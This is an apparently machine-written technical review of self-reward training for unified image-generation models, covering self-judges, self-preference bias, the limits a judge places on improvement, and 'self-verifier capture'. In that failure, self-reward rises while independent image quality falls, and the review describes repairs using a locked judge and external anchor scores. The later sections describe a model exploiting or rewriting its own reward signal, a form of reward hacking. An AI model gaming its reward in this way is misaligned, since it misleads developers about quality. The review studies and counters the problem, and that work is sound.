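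Conventional scores and Qwen's scores sometimes move in opposite directions. When the untrained BAGEL used chain of thought, its conventional colour score rose from 70.62 to 80.95, while its score from Qwen fell slightly, from 89.30 to 88.85. The conventional scores should also be treated with caution, because they put BAGEL at 72.15 on spatial relations and Janus-Pro at 20.61, while Qwen's scores for the two models were less than two points apart. Jin and colleagues give no conventional scores for the models trained by outside judges, so there is no independent check on the self-judge's narrow lead.

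Human ratings could help settle these disagreements, but none of the three papers reports any for images from its trained models. Wu and colleagues' HumanPref measure is a score from 0 to 10 given by Gemini 2.5 Flash, and they state that it isn't a human study. They note that the muted, pale style of some trained images scored higher on their preference measures, but it is unknown whether people would also prefer it.

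### Does a model favour its own images?

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score its own outputs above equally good outputs from other models. It could inflate a self-judge's scores, but its effect on training depends on how the method uses those scores.

During self-reward, all the candidates come from the same model, so an equal bonus for each one doesn't change their order. Best-of-eight selection still picks the same image, and DPO still gets the same preferred and rejected images. GRPO subtracts the group's average, which removes the bonus.

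Methods that use absolute scores are more vulnerable. UniCorn drops a prompt if its best image scores below 7 out of 10, so a bonus of one point would let in images that deserve only a 6. In SRUM, an object that deserves −0.6 in a perfect layout has a weight of −0.10, and a bonus of 0.3 would raise that weight to 0.20. The model would then learn to imitate an object that training should have discouraged.

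A judge could also give higher scores to images that are typical of its model's style. This would distort rankings too, because the most typical candidates would tend to win regardless of quality. The correlation of 0.58 between BAGEL's scores and the Qwen evaluator's is some evidence against this, since a strong preference unrelated to quality should have lowered it. But a correlation can't detect a bonus added equally to every image's score, or a preference that both judges share.

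A direct test would have a model score its own images alongside another model's images that people had rated equally good. Neither Jin and colleagues nor Han, Fang and colleagues report such a test. Han, Fang and colleagues did compare BAGEL with GPT-4o on Omni-RewardBench and MMRB2, two benchmarks for models that judge generated content, and concluded that BAGEL is a strong judge, but they don't report separate results for BAGEL's own images.

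Han, Fang and colleagues also acknowledge that language-model judges can be sensitive to how instructions are worded and how candidates are presented. Fan and colleagues found a bias of this kind in BAGEL, which tends to pick the first or third of four images. UniCorn avoids this position bias because its Judge scores each image separately.

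## Do the gains compound over rounds, or do they stall?

After one round of self-reward, the improved model can generate new images, judge them and train on them again. Each round should bring a smaller gain than the one before unless the judge also improves, because training can only remove errors that the judge detects. There is limited evidence that training the generator also improves the judge, and few researchers have run a second full round.

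### How the judge limits the generator

An illustrative calculation with invented numbers shows the problem. Suppose a model draws 100 images. Of these, 40 are right, 40 have errors that the judge can see, and 20 have errors that it can't see. The judge accepts 90% of the right images and 10% of those with visible errors. It also accepts 90% of those with unseen errors, since it can't tell them from right ones. That makes 36, 4 and 18 accepted images, and 36 out of 58 is 62%. If training makes the model reproduce exactly the accepted mix, the shares change as follows:

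| Round | Right | Visible errors | Unseen errors | Judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40.0% | 40.0% | 20.0% | 58% |
| 1 | 62.1% | 6.9% | 31.0% | 84% |
| 2 | 66.1% | 0.8% | 33.1% | 89% |
| 3 | 66.6% | 0.1% | 33.3% | 90% |

The share of correct images never exceeds two thirds, and unseen errors grow from 20% towards 33%. The model's own verdicts don't reveal this, because the judge ends up accepting 90% of the images even though a third of them are wrong. The non-unification score can therefore fall while the share of unseen errors grows.

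The ceiling exists because there were twice as many right images as unseen errors at the start, and the judge treats both alike. If it accepts right images at a rate $a_c$ and unseen errors at a rate $a_u$, the ratio of their shares after $n$ rounds is

$$\frac{c_n}{u_n} = \frac{c_0}{u_0}\left(\frac{a_c}{a_u}\right)^{n}.$$

A better judge raises the limit. If it could detect half of the errors it now misses, there would be four right images for every one with an unseen error, and the limit would be 80%. With even a slight ability to detect the hidden errors, progress would be slow but would have no hard limit. For example, with $a_u$ at 80% instead of 90%, the share of right images would reach about 87% after ten rounds.

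Unlike in this calculation, a real generator doesn't copy its training mix exactly. It may generalise from accepted images to prompts it wasn't trained on, or pick up new errors. The calculation also pools all prompts, but a model that gets a certain prompt wrong every time has no correct image for that prompt to learn from.

GRPO also gets no training signal from a prompt when all its images get the same score. If each group has four independent images with yes-or-no verdicts, all four verdicts in the illustration agree in 14% of groups at the start and in 66% once the judge accepts nine images out of ten. The few remaining rejections don't help either, because by then the judge rejects correct images as often as incorrect ones.

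### Two theories from language models

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, gave a general form of this argument for language models. They define the generation-verification gap as the improvement in quality that a model gets by filtering or reweighting its outputs with its own judgements:

$$\text{gap}(f) = J(f_w) - J(f).$$

Here $J(f)$ is the average true quality of the outputs of model $f$, and $J(f_w)$ is the average after reweighting those outputs by the model's own scores. In the illustration, the gap is 22 points before the first round, 4 before the second and half a point before the third. The definition assumes that training can reproduce the reweighted outputs, so the gap is what a perfect learner would gain in one round.

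In one set of experiments, repeated self-improvement levelled off after two or three rounds. On factual questions, models were little or no better at checking answers than at giving them, since both take much the same knowledge. Unified image models may do better here because their understanding branches often have facts that their generation branches fail to use, as the tests with invented people showed. A judge can therefore add knowledge that was missing from the picture.

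*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) describes self-improvement as "sharpening". In their theory, the model's self-reward is the probability it already gives to an answer, and training concentrates its output on the most probable answer. The model learns to produce at the first attempt what it could previously find only by drawing many samples and choosing among them, but it learns no new facts.

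This works only if the best answer turns up often enough in the samples. The theory measures this with a coverage coefficient,

$$C = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi(y^*(x)\mid x)}\right],$$

where $\pi$ is the original model and $y^*(x)$ is the answer it rates most highly for prompt $x$. The larger $C$ is, the more samples training needs. Suppose that a model draws an acceptable image for a hard prompt once in 20 attempts. Ten candidates, the number that Han and colleagues used, would then include an acceptable one only 40% of the time.

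Sharpening also assumes that a high self-reward means a good answer. If the model rates a wrong answer highest, sharpening makes it give that answer more often. The theory applies only loosely to images, because a prompt such as "three kites" has many good pictures rather than one best answer, and because the score comes from the understanding branch rather than from the generator's own probabilities. The theory also assumes a fixed judge, but a shared judge changes during training, so the limit on improvement could change too.

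### Does training the generator improve the judge?

Han and colleagues present the main evidence that training a model to generate images also makes it a better judge of them. They trained Janus-Pro and Show-o only on image generation, then compared each trained model with its original as a judge. Both versions judged the same images, which the original had generated. Where they disagreed, Qwen2.5-VL-72B decided which was right. The win rate is the share of disagreements that the trained model won, so 50% means no change in accuracy.

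| Category | Janus-Pro's image score, before and after | Judge's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 53.22 → 73.41 | 54.62% |
| Texture | 38.63 → 53.93 | 65.22% |
| Spatial relations | 16.81 → 23.73 | 26.67% |
| Shape | 33.49 → 38.63 | 53.85% |
| Complex scenes | 37.73 → 38.57 | 75.00% |
| Non-spatial relations | 31.40 → 31.45 | 75.00% |

The average win rate was 58%. About 80% of the corrected verdicts were former false accepts. With DPO, the proportion varied between roughly 60% and 100% during training. Correcting false accepts would raise the ceiling in the illustration because it exposes errors that were previously missed.

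The 80% figure covers the judge's corrections but not its new mistakes. It could also arise if the judge had just become stricter about the old pictures. When most of the pictures a judge has accepted are bad, even rejecting some of them at random will mostly be right, and the win rate will exceed 50%. Ruling this out would require knowing how often the trained judge rejected good pictures.

The results by category don't show image generation and judging improving together. Colour had by far the largest gain in image quality, but the judge's win rate there was close to 50%. The judge did best on complex scenes and non-spatial relations, where the images barely improved. On spatial relations, the images got better while the judge apparently got worse. The spatial win rate was below 50% in each of nine trained versions of Janus-Pro, ranging from 27% to 45%, including one version trained with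 outside reward models and one trained on data selected by Qwen. The nine versions aren't independent, since they share a starting model and test images, but the consistency is still notable.

Small numbers add to the uncertainty. Each category has 300 prompts, but the win rate counts only disagreements, and the paper doesn't report how many there were. The smallest counts that fit the percentages are 4 out of 15 for spatial relations and 15 out of 23 for texture. If those are the real counts, chance alone would produce a texture result at least this good about one time in 10, and a spatial result at least this bad about one time in 17. Show-o's figures are even less informative. Its win rate was exactly 50% in four categories, probably because its lenient judge changed no verdicts there, and 100% in the other two, which could mean a single disagreement in each.

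Ordinary tests give modest evidence that SFT improved Janus-Pro's understanding. Its score rose from 32.86 to 35.24 on MMMU, and by 0.1 to 0.7 points on MMBench and two other question-answering tests. But it fell from 89.04 to 88.45 on POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that aren't in the picture. That drop contradicts Han and colleagues' description of the trained model as consistently better. POPE is the test closest to the judge's job of checking what is in an image.

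### Why both branches might change together

To explain co-improvement, Han and colleagues examine how a training step on one image changes the model's output for another. They measure this with the empirical neural tangent kernel, which compares how the two outputs respond to small changes in the weights. If both outputs respond similarly to changes in the same weights, the kernel is large and learning one example strongly affects the other.

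Suppose the model once drew four kites for "three kites" and its judge accepted the picture. Training on a good image for a similar prompt, such as "three balloons", should make the model less likely to draw the bad picture for "three kites". The same kernel appears in their equation for the judge, so the judge should also become less likely to match that picture to that prompt. The link between the two changes is

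$$\Delta U = \Delta G - \Delta \log \pi(x_0).$$

Here $x_0$ is the bad picture, and $\Delta G$ is the change in the log-probability of generating it from the prompt. $\Delta U$ is the change in the log-probability the understanding branch assigns to the prompt given the picture. The last term is the change in how probable the picture is across all prompts.

Suppose training makes the bad picture 20% less probable for the prompt "three kites" and 5% less probable overall. The probability of the false match is then multiplied by $0.80/0.95 \approx 0.84$, so the judge improves. But if the picture becomes 30% less probable overall, the factor is $0.80/0.70 \approx 1.14$, and the judge gets worse. The generator and judge therefore improve together only if training reduces the bad picture's probability by a larger percentage for this prompt than overall.

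Han and colleagues argue that it does, but they never measure the kernel. They use the similarity between examples as a proxy, using a small text model to compare prompts and comparing images by their pixels and local structure. The prompts on which the model had corrected its false accepts had close neighbours in the training data, with an average similarity of about 0.8, higher than for randomly chosen prompts. The model also became less likely to redraw the bad pictures. These findings fit the theory, but they also fit a simpler explanation, that models improve most on prompts that resemble their training data.

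The derivation has strong assumptions too. It treats all prompts as equally likely and uses Bayes' rule to obtain the judge's probabilities from the generator's, as if the two branches were exact inverses. It also assumes that both branches use the same image tokens, but Janus-Pro, which supplied most of the evidence, encodes images separately for each task. The theory concerns the probability of the whole prompt, while the judge in the experiments answered a question with a 1 or a 0, so the argument needs an added threshold to turn that probability into a 1 or a 0.

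The theory is also hard to reconcile with experiments by Wang, Chen and colleagues. They trained Show-o to draw false facts, and its answers stayed nearly unchanged, even though it uses the same transformer and image tokenizer for drawing and answering. But learning a false name for an object may differ from learning to match a prompt.

### Returning to discarded prompts

If both branches improve, the model should be able to learn from prompts it previously failed. Han and colleagues tested this with curriculum replay. Their original procedure set aside every prompt for which the judge accepted none of ten images. Halfway through the 20 epochs (passes over the data) of SFT, the partly trained model generated and judged new images for these prompts, and they added any accepted images to the training set.

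Replay recovered 1,091 prompts for Janus-Pro with both the generator and the judge improved, 603 with only the generator improved, and 649 with only the judge improved. Improving both recovered more prompts than improving either alone, but fewer than the two separate counts added together, so there is no sign that improving one branch increases the gain from improving the other.

Some prompts may have been recovered more by luck than because the model improved. If the judge accepts one image in ten for a prompt, all ten attempts will fail 35% of the time, and another ten attempts would have a 65% chance of producing at least one accepted image without any training. The paper reports zero recoveries for the two original branches, but this seems to follow from the definition of the discard pool rather than from a fresh attempt. Recovery also means only that the judge accepted an image, and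 false accepts may be especially common for these prompts because they were the hardest for the model.

The extra data had a mixed effect on image quality. The table compares the gain from the original SFT data with the further gain from adding replay.

| Benchmark | Model | Gain from SFT | Further gain from replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| T2I-CompBench++ | Janus-Pro | 8.08 | 0.89 |
| | Show-o | 3.01 | 0.15 |
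| GenEval | Janus-Pro | 0.53 | 0.98 |
| | Show-o | 1.29 | 1.82 |
| Science-T2I | Janus-Pro | 0.58 | 0.11 |
| | Show-o | 0.50 | 0.82 |

Further gains on T2I-CompBench++, the source of the training prompts, were small, as one would expect near a ceiling. This was true for Janus-Pro even though its training set grew by at least 48%. On GenEval, replay produced larger gains than the original data had, but they are still small and come from single runs. Replay at epoch 4 instead of epoch 10 helped slightly less, with a T2I-CompBench++ score of 43.86 rather than 44.18.

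A stronger judge helped only slightly more. When Qwen2.5-VL-72B selected the training images instead of Janus-Pro, the score reached 44.78, 1.5 points higher than after one round of self-judgement. Either Janus-Pro's blind spots weren't the main limit at this stage, or one round was too short for them to matter.

Replay is also less than a full second round. The model generates new images only for the prompts it had discarded. The images that the original judge accepted stay in the training set, including any wrongly accepted ones that the improved judge might now reject.

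### Understanding under a frozen judge

SRUM offers a useful contrast because it has a frozen judge. The results of Jin and colleagues show almost no co-improvement.

| Test | BAGEL | SRUM | SFT without rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| MME, perception | 1687 | 1673 | 1682 |
| MME, cognition | 701 | 677 | 683 |
| MMVP | 69.3 | 70.0 | 68.7 |
| MMBench | 85.0 | 84.8 | 84.6 |
| MathVista | 73.1 | 73.0 | 72.8 |
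| MM-Vet | 67.2 | 67.0 | 66.5 |
| MMMU | 55.3 | 55.2 | 55.0 |

Six of the seven scores fell after SRUM, most by a trivial amount. The largest drop was about 3%, on the cognition part of MME. The only gain, which Jin and colleagues highlight, was on MMVP, where the score rose from 69.3 to 70.0. That test has 150 pairs of questions, so the rise amounts to one more correct pair.

The SRUM paper also measures the activity of two groups of parameters, one associated with understanding and the other with generation. Ordinary SFT suppressed whichever group was less relevant to the task, while SRUM strengthened the relevant group and kept the other active. The paper interprets this as a sign of more robust representations. The understanding scores offer little support for this, because SRUM and SFT differ by less than a point on four of the tests, and SFT did better on both parts of MME.

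Because the judge's scores stayed flat, a developer could use it for a second round without worrying that the first had damaged it. Jin and colleagues cite the stable scores as a sign of potential for further iterations, but their main experiments don't include a second round. A judge that hasn't improved has the same blind spots, so another round could remove only errors that the judge could already detect but the first round had left.

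Other methods also give little evidence that training on generation improves understanding. With SUDER, GvU and UniCorn, the changes in understanding were small or uneven.

### How many rounds have researchers run?

Three of the six main self-reward methods stop after one round of drawing, judging and training, not counting the partial replay by Han and colleagues. The other three judge images repeatedly or make several passes over their data, but within a single training run.

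| Method or study | How often the model draws and judges | Evidence on continued gains |
|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Once, plus one replay of discarded prompts | T2I-CompBench++ rose by 8.1 points, then by 0.9 |
| SRUM | Once | None |
| UniCorn | Once | Scores kept rising as the data grew to 20,000 samples |
| SUDER | Five passes over the data | T2I-CompBench rose from 39.0 to 50.7 over the whole run |
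| GvU | Throughout GRPO training | GenEval rose from 0.68 to 0.81 over the whole run |
| Thawkar and colleagues | Throughout about 10,000 steps | Rewards rose without levelling off |

None of these results compares one complete round with the next. UniCorn's experiment tests the effect of more data, not more rounds. SUDER's experiment, in which two copies of the model take turns scoring each other, is closer to an alternating process, but its benefit may come from keeping the two tasks separate. Yang and colleagues designed HermesFlow for repeated rounds, but Han and colleagues tested it and found no gain over Show-o.

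Second rounds are rare even though a round takes little compute. One round of SRUM took under 17 GPU-hours for scoring and training, and Han and colleagues trained their models in seven or eight hours on four GPUs.

The run by Thawkar and colleagues is the most informative about longer training, because the judge learns along with the generator. Their schedule alternates three steps of question answering with two of image generation, so the Solver that supplies the Generator's rewards keeps changing. During training, the Proposer's questions became harder for the Solver, and the generation rewards rose on all three models. Rising rewards can mean that the images improved or that the judge began giving higher scores to images of the same quality. However, checkpoints (saved versions of the model) with higher rewards also tended to have higher GenEval scores, most clearly for the part of the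 reward based on answering questions. This makes it less likely that more lenient scoring explains the whole rise, although any two quantities that grow during training will be correlated.

The researchers varied the order of training to test whether a better judge leads to a better generator. The understanding scores below are averages over six tests.

| Training | BLIP3-o understanding | BLIP3-o GenEval | BAGEL understanding | BAGEL GenEval |
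|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7 | 84 | 74.0 | 82 |
| Understanding only | 73.5 | 83 | 75.7 | 81 |
| Generation only | 71.7 | 86 | 74.0 | 83 |
| Understanding, then generation | 72.9 | 85 | 75.7 | 83 |
| Alternating | 73.9 | 87 | 76.6 | 85 |

Alternating between training the Solver and the Generator gave the best results on both models, which is consistent with the idea that each improvement in the judge makes the next generation step more useful. But if better judgement were the main cause, training the Solver first should also have helped, because the Generator would have had an improved judge from its first step. Instead, this order did no better than training the Generator with the original Solver, and on BLIP3-o it did one point worse. Each stage may have had too few steps, but the paper doesn't report how they were divided. The differences may also be noise, since GenEval fell by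 a point on both models even when the Generator received no training.

Thawkar and colleagues expect a limit to the gains. They describe their method as drawing out abilities that the frozen backbone already has, and they acknowledge that the supervision can only be as good as the Solver. When they used the same internal rewards to update all of BLIP3-o's weights instead of small adapters, the model became slightly worse than before, with its MMMU score falling from 50.6 to 50.2 and its GenEval score from 84 to 83.

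Successive rounds have worked better in text models, at least for a while. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, two rounds of self-reward training raised the share of answers that an automatic grader preferred to GPT-4 Turbo's from 9.9% to 15.4% and then to 20.4%, so the second round added almost as much as the first. But the answers more than doubled in length over the two rounds, and automatic graders tend to favour long answers, so part of the continued gain may come from a change in style.

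## Does self-reward reinforce the model's own errors, and can that be prevented?

Self-reward can reinforce a model's errors so strongly that training makes its images worse. The clearest evidence comes from a single preprint, *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (Chen and Pan, 2026). Chen and Pan trained a unified model on its own judgements and found that its self-reward rose while independent measures of its images fell, which they call self-verifier capture. They prevented it by freezing the judge's weights early in training and having outside models score about one image in sixteen. No other group has replicated the study, and it covers only two models, both of which generate images by flow matching.

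### One training loop in four versions

The main experiments use Scale-RAE, which joins a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to a flow generator with 2.4 billion. The generator produces images in the feature space of SigLIP 2, an image encoder. The language model can therefore evaluate an image from these features without decoding them into pixels, so self-reward takes little compute.

Chen and Pan compared two kinds of reward. For the semantic reward, the language model receives the image features and the prompt and judges whether they match. The reward is the logit of the word "Yes", which is the raw score the model gives that word before it converts its scores into probabilities:

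$$R_{\text{sem}}(z, x; \psi) = \ell_{\text{yes}}\big(\omega(z), x; \psi\big).$$

Here $z$ stands for the image features, $x$ for the prompt, $\omega$ for a fixed layer that prepares the features for the language model, and $\psi$ for the judge's weights. The other reward served as a control. It measures how accurately the generator predicts how to remove noise added to a finished image, which reflects the model's confidence in the image but doesn't check whether the image matches the prompt.

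Each of the two rewards was tested with a frozen judge and with a shared one. All four versions trained the same LoRA adapters, $\phi$, on top of fixed base weights $\theta_{\text{base}}$. The frozen judge used only $\theta_{\text{base}}$, while the shared judge used $\theta_{\text{base}} + \phi$. The generators had the same capacity to learn, so any difference between the frozen and shared versions must come from the weights used for scoring.

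Each version had five training runs with different random seeds. Each run lasted 2,000 GRPO updates, with 12 images for one prompt in each update. The prompts were COCO captions, excluding any that closely resembled a benchmark prompt. To track quality independently, the researchers averaged the scores of HPSv2, PickScore and ImageReward, three models that predict which images people will prefer. These scores did not influence training in these runs.

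### Why a shared judge changes even without a gradient

A model trained on its own reward might learn to score its images more generously instead of improving them. A stop-gradient seems to rule this out. It makes the training procedure treat each image's advantage as a fixed number, so no update can aim to raise the reward by changing the judge. The adapters change only to make well-scored images more probable and badly scored ones less probable:

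$$\phi_{k+1} = \phi_k + \eta\,\nabla_\phi \mathcal{J}(\theta_k),$$

where $k$ counts the updates, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\mathcal{J}$ is the generator's training objective.

But the shared judge uses those adapters too. After the update, the same image and prompt can get a different score:

$$R\big(z,x;\,\theta_{\text{base}}+\phi_{k+1}\big) \neq R\big(z,x;\,\theta_{\text{base}}+\phi_k\big).$$

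The judge changes as a side effect of training the generator, and nothing in the objective keeps the judge accurate. For example, an update that makes the model more likely to draw four kites for the prompt "three kites" also alters weights that the language model uses to compare the picture with the prompt.

Chen and Pan call this route rewriting. The other route is exploitation, in which training shifts the generator towards images that the judge scores too highly. This can happen without any change in the judge, so freezing the judge prevents rewriting but not exploitation.

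### Worse images with higher self-reward

The table shows the average change from the untrained model, in points out of 100. Variety measures how much the images for one prompt differ from each other, relative to the untrained model, which is set to 1.

| Reward | Judge | GenEval | DPG-Bench | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | Frozen | −7.6 | −3.0 | 0.91 |
| Semantic | Shared | −9.4 | −3.9 | 0.85 |
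| Denoising | Frozen | −0.3 | Not reported | 0.60 |
| Denoising | Shared | −0.2 | Not reported | 0.56 |

With the semantic reward, the GenEval loss under a frozen judge was about four fifths of the loss under a shared one. Exploitation was therefore the larger problem on this benchmark, and a developer who only freezes the judge would still end up with a worse generator. In a separate set of runs, however, the panel's score fell twice as far with a shared judge (1.19) as with a frozen one (0.58).

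The main evidence for rewriting comes from two other measurements. For each run, Chen and Pan put the changes in self-reward and in the panel's score on a standard scale, then subtracted the second from the first. The difference was 4.85 to 6.51 in the five runs with a shared judge and 1.93 to 2.99 in the five with a frozen judge. If sharing the judge had no effect, there would be only a 1 in 252 chance that the five shared-judge runs would have the five largest differences.

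They also tested the judge directly on 300 prompts set aside before training, each with one image that matched it and one that didn't. They measured how often the judge scored the matching image higher (the ranking AUC, where guessing gives 0.5). The frozen judge stayed at 0.812, while the shared judge fell to 0.630 in the median run. The shared judge did worst, at 0.585, when the mismatched image was a near miss. This case is the most relevant to self-reward because a generator's errors are usually near misses.

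The images remained varied and plausible. Chen and Pan computed how probable the new images were under the untrained model, and typical images from both semantic versions fell within the range that covers 95% of that model's own output. But the images departed from the prompt. In one, a cat that should have been looking out of a window faced the viewer, and in another, a white truck became a van.

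An appendix reports a blind study with 100 prompts and three non-expert raters, not counting a fourth who failed the attention checks. Leaving out ties, the raters judged the untrained model's image more faithful to the prompt than the frozen-judge version's in 68% of comparisons, and more faithful than the shared-judge version's in 74%. They had no clear preference on rendering quality in either comparison. When they found a trained model's image less faithful, they most often cited errors in actions or poses, then in spatial relations and the scene, and much less often wrong objects.

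The raters agreed only moderately, and all the images for each version came from a single training run, the one with the median GenEval score. Even so, the results make it unlikely that the decline is just an artifact of automated scoring.

### A frozen judge goes stale

The frozen judge's weights stay the same, but the images it judges change. Chen and Pan found that the correlation between its ranking of the current images and the panel's fell from 0.76 at the start to 0.18 at the end, so the judge had become a poor guide to which new images were better.

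Part of this fall would occur with any imperfect judge, because the images the model generates after training differ mostly in ways the judge can't detect. But GRPO learns from the ranking of the current images, so an unreliable ranking misdirects training whatever its cause.

Chen and Pan tried retraining the judge periodically over five rounds of 2,000 updates, with three random seeds. Between rounds, they trained the judge on current images that it had labelled itself, then froze it again. The judge's agreement with the panel recovered briefly after each refresh, but less each time, with its peak falling from 0.50 after the first refresh to 0.19 after the fourth. Because the labels came from the judge, they contained no new information about the errors it was missing.

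Jin and colleagues found that BAGEL's scores on ordinary understanding tests hardly changed after one round of SRUM. Those tests use fixed images and questions, so they don't measure whether BAGEL can still correctly rank images from its newly trained generator. The stable scores are therefore a weak reason to repeat a method such as SRUM.

### Confident mistakes in language models

Self-rewarded language models have a similar problem. Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model without giving it the correct answers. One of their rewards used majority voting, in which each attempt earns 1 if its answer is the most common one and 0 otherwise. They measured the error in the rewards as

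$$\rho_{\text{noise}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}|r_i - r_i^\star|,$$

where $G$ is the number of attempts, $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, and $r_i^\star$ is the reward it would get if the correct answer were known.

Suppose that 6 of 16 attempts give the same wrong answer, 5 give the right one, and the other 5 are scattered among different answers. The vote wrongly rewards the 6 and wrongly denies a reward to the 5, so 11 of the 16 rewards are wrong. If the model is more confident in its mistake and gives that wrong answer 10 times and the right one 4 times, 14 of the 16 are wrong.

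The next table shows average scores on six sets of mathematics problems. The last column gives the share of problems with at least one correct answer in eight attempts.

| Source of the reward | Average score | One of eight right |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 25.7 | 54.8 |
| The model as judge of its answers | 13.4 | 22.5 |
| How common each answer is | 27.1 | 31.6 |
| Majority vote | 33.0 | 47.1 |
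| Two models combined | 37.5 | 52.8 |
| Correct answers | 38.9 | 55.5 |

Using the model as its own judge cut its average score almost in half. Of the self-rewards tested, this one most resembles asking an image model whether a picture matches its prompt. The others improved the average, including two newer ones that reached 33.7 and 35.3. But every self-reward lowered the share of problems that the model could solve in at least one of eight attempts. That fits the sharpening theory, since a model that concentrates on its most likely answers will produce the right one less often when its most likely answer is wrong.

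In another experiment, Tan and colleagues deliberately corrupted correct rewards for arithmetic problems. For the same amount of error, rewarding wrong answers did more harm than failing to reward right ones. Rewarding a wrong answer trains the model to repeat the mistake, while failing to reward a right one only weakens a useful training signal. If the same holds for images, a model that judges its own outputs should err on the side of strictness.

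To remedy this, they trained two models on different parts of the data and rewarded both according to their pooled answers, which makes the reward depend less on either model's confidence. They then merged the two into one model, which scored nearly as well as one trained on the correct answers. In the closest experiment with images, Hong and colleagues had two copies of Janus-Pro score each other, which also worked better than a single model. However, two copies of the same model start with the same errors, so this approach probably can't remove an error that both make consistently.

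### When generator and judge get worse together

Training a unified model to generate images from bad examples can also damage its ability to judge images, even without reinforcement learning. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) call this co-degradation in *Self-Contradiction as Self-Improvement*, the first version of a study that Han and colleagues later revised for ICLR 2026. They fine-tuned Janus-Pro-1B, the smaller Janus-Pro model, on entirely corrupted data, and both its generation and its understanding declined. They regard small models and poor training data as the main risk factors.

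The theory behind co-improvement also predicts this outcome. If learning from a correct picture makes the judge less likely to accept a similar wrong one, learning from a wrong picture can have the opposite effect. The experiment used entirely corrupted data, though, which is an extreme case. A self-judge with some ability to detect errors would choose a mix of good and bad images, and the experiment doesn't show how many bad ones would cause harm.

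The model's non-unification score improved during co-degradation, as it does during co-improvement. A model that draws worse images and loses its ability to reject them will appear more consistent. Self-reward is equally misleading during capture. Developers therefore need a check that doesn't come from the current judge, such as an external model or a fixed set of images with known errors. Han and colleagues recommend checking the quality of the training data before starting.

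Chen and Pan found an internal warning sign in the difference between the judge's scores as it changed during training and the scores of an early copy of it. As this difference grew, external benchmark scores fell, with a correlation of −0.89 in runs without outside scores. However, both quantities move steadily during training, which inflates the correlation.

### Locking the judge and checking a few images

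Chen and Pan's repair has three parts, the first of which is to freeze the judge. The judge shares the generator's changing weights for the first 250 updates, then keeps a fixed copy of them. Using a shared judge had widened the gap between self-reward and the panel's scores, and freezing the judge removed 89% of that increase.

The delay is meant to let the judge adapt to the generator's early changes, but the evidence that this helps is mixed. The panel's score fell almost equally with the delayed lock (0.54) and with a judge frozen from the start (0.58). GenEval fell by 4.6 points with the delayed lock, compared with 7.6 in the earlier frozen-judge runs, but those numbers come from separate sets of experiments.

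The locked judge then scores each image four times, with noise making up 0%, 25%, 50% and 75% of the mixture. The reward is the sum of the four "Yes" logits. An image whose features happen to trigger a high score when clean may lose that advantage once noise is added, whereas a cat by a window should stay recognisable under more noise. This adds only a few passes through the language model, because the images stay in feature form.

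The remaining part is external anchors, which are scores from the outside panel for a small share of the images. The method uses the warning sign described above to decide when to request them. For each image, it computes the difference $h$ between the current judge's score and the locked judge's score. When these differences are unusually large across recent updates, it renders the three images with the highest $h$ and sends them to the panel. If this happens in a quarter of the updates, and each update has 12 images, the panel scores

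$$\tfrac{1}{4}\times\tfrac{3}{12} = \tfrac{1}{16}$$

of all images.

The panel and the self-judge use different scales, so the method converts each panel score to its position among scores for the untrained model's images. A score above 84% of them becomes about +1, and a score above only 16% becomes about −1. These values replace the self-reward for the three selected images. The other nine images keep their standardised self-reward $\tilde{s}$ with a correction:

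$$y = \tilde{s} + b_0 + b_1 h.$$

The method estimates $b_0$ and $b_1$ from the images that the panel scored. In practice $b_1$ was negative, so the more the current judge had inflated an image's score, the more reward the image lost. For example, with invented values of $b_0 = 0$ and $b_1 = -0.4$, an image with a self-reward of 1.2 and an inflation of 2 would end up with a reward of $1.2 - 0.8 = 0.4$. A few outside scores can therefore change the ranking of images that the panel never receives.

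A simpler version without the extra noise levels shows that locking and anchoring address different parts of the problem. The table gives the change in the panel's score for different shares of anchored images.

| Images with an outside score | Locked judge | Shared judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.54 | −1.19 |
| 1 in 64 | −0.36 | −0.98 |
| 1 in 16 | −0.03 | −0.59 |
| 1 in 4 | +0.14 | −0.27 |

Anchoring one image in 16 almost eliminated the decline when the judge was locked, but even one in four wasn't enough when the judge was shared. The same panel supplied both the anchors and these measurements, so benchmark scores are needed to confirm that the images improved.

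### How well the repair worked

The next table gives those scores for Scale-RAE and for Show-o2, a unified flow model with about 1.5 billion parameters and a different image representation. Each trained version had five runs. The last column gives Scale-RAE's time per update in seconds.

| Training | Scale-RAE, GenEval | Scale-RAE, DPG | Show-o2, GenEval | Show-o2, DPG | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
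| None | 0.495 | 76.9 | 0.730 | 85.0 | – |
| Locked judge, no anchors | 0.449 | 74.5 | 0.694 | 82.1 | 2.51 |
| Locked judge, anchors on 1/16 | 0.544 | 78.3 | 0.755 | 85.5 | 2.64 |
| The same, with four noise levels | 0.585 | 80.5 | 0.780 | 86.2 | 2.88 |
| Full repair, with targeted anchors | 0.602 | 81.3 | 0.792 | 86.5 | 2.91 |
| Panel scores every image | 0.515 | 77.8 | 0.743 | 85.2 | 7.43 |
| Qwen2.5-VL scores every image | 0.560 | 79.0 | 0.768 | 85.9 | 10.38 |

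On Scale-RAE, anchors account for most of the recovery, raising GenEval by 9.5 points. The extra noise levels added 4.1 points, and choosing when and where to use the anchors added 1.7. Targeting the anchors this way mattered more when they were scarce. With outside scores for one image in 64, evenly scheduled anchors gave 0.501 and targeted ones gave 0.535.

Show-o2 also got worse without anchors, losing 3.6 points on GenEval and 2.9 on DPG-Bench, so the problem isn't specific to Scale-RAE. But Chen and Pan tested only the locked judge without anchors on Show-o2 and didn't repeat the comparison of frozen and shared judges, so the evidence that the judge itself deteriorates comes only from Scale-RAE.

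The full repair beat Qwen2.5-VL, a separate 7-billion-parameter judge that scored every image, on both benchmarks and with both models. Its smallest lead was 0.6 points, for Show-o2 on DPG-Bench, and the 95% confidence interval barely excluded zero. Human raters also preferred the repaired Scale-RAE's images for faithfulness in 61% of comparisons, excluding ties. The raters didn't compare the repaired model with the untrained one, so there is no direct human evidence that the full training improved the images.

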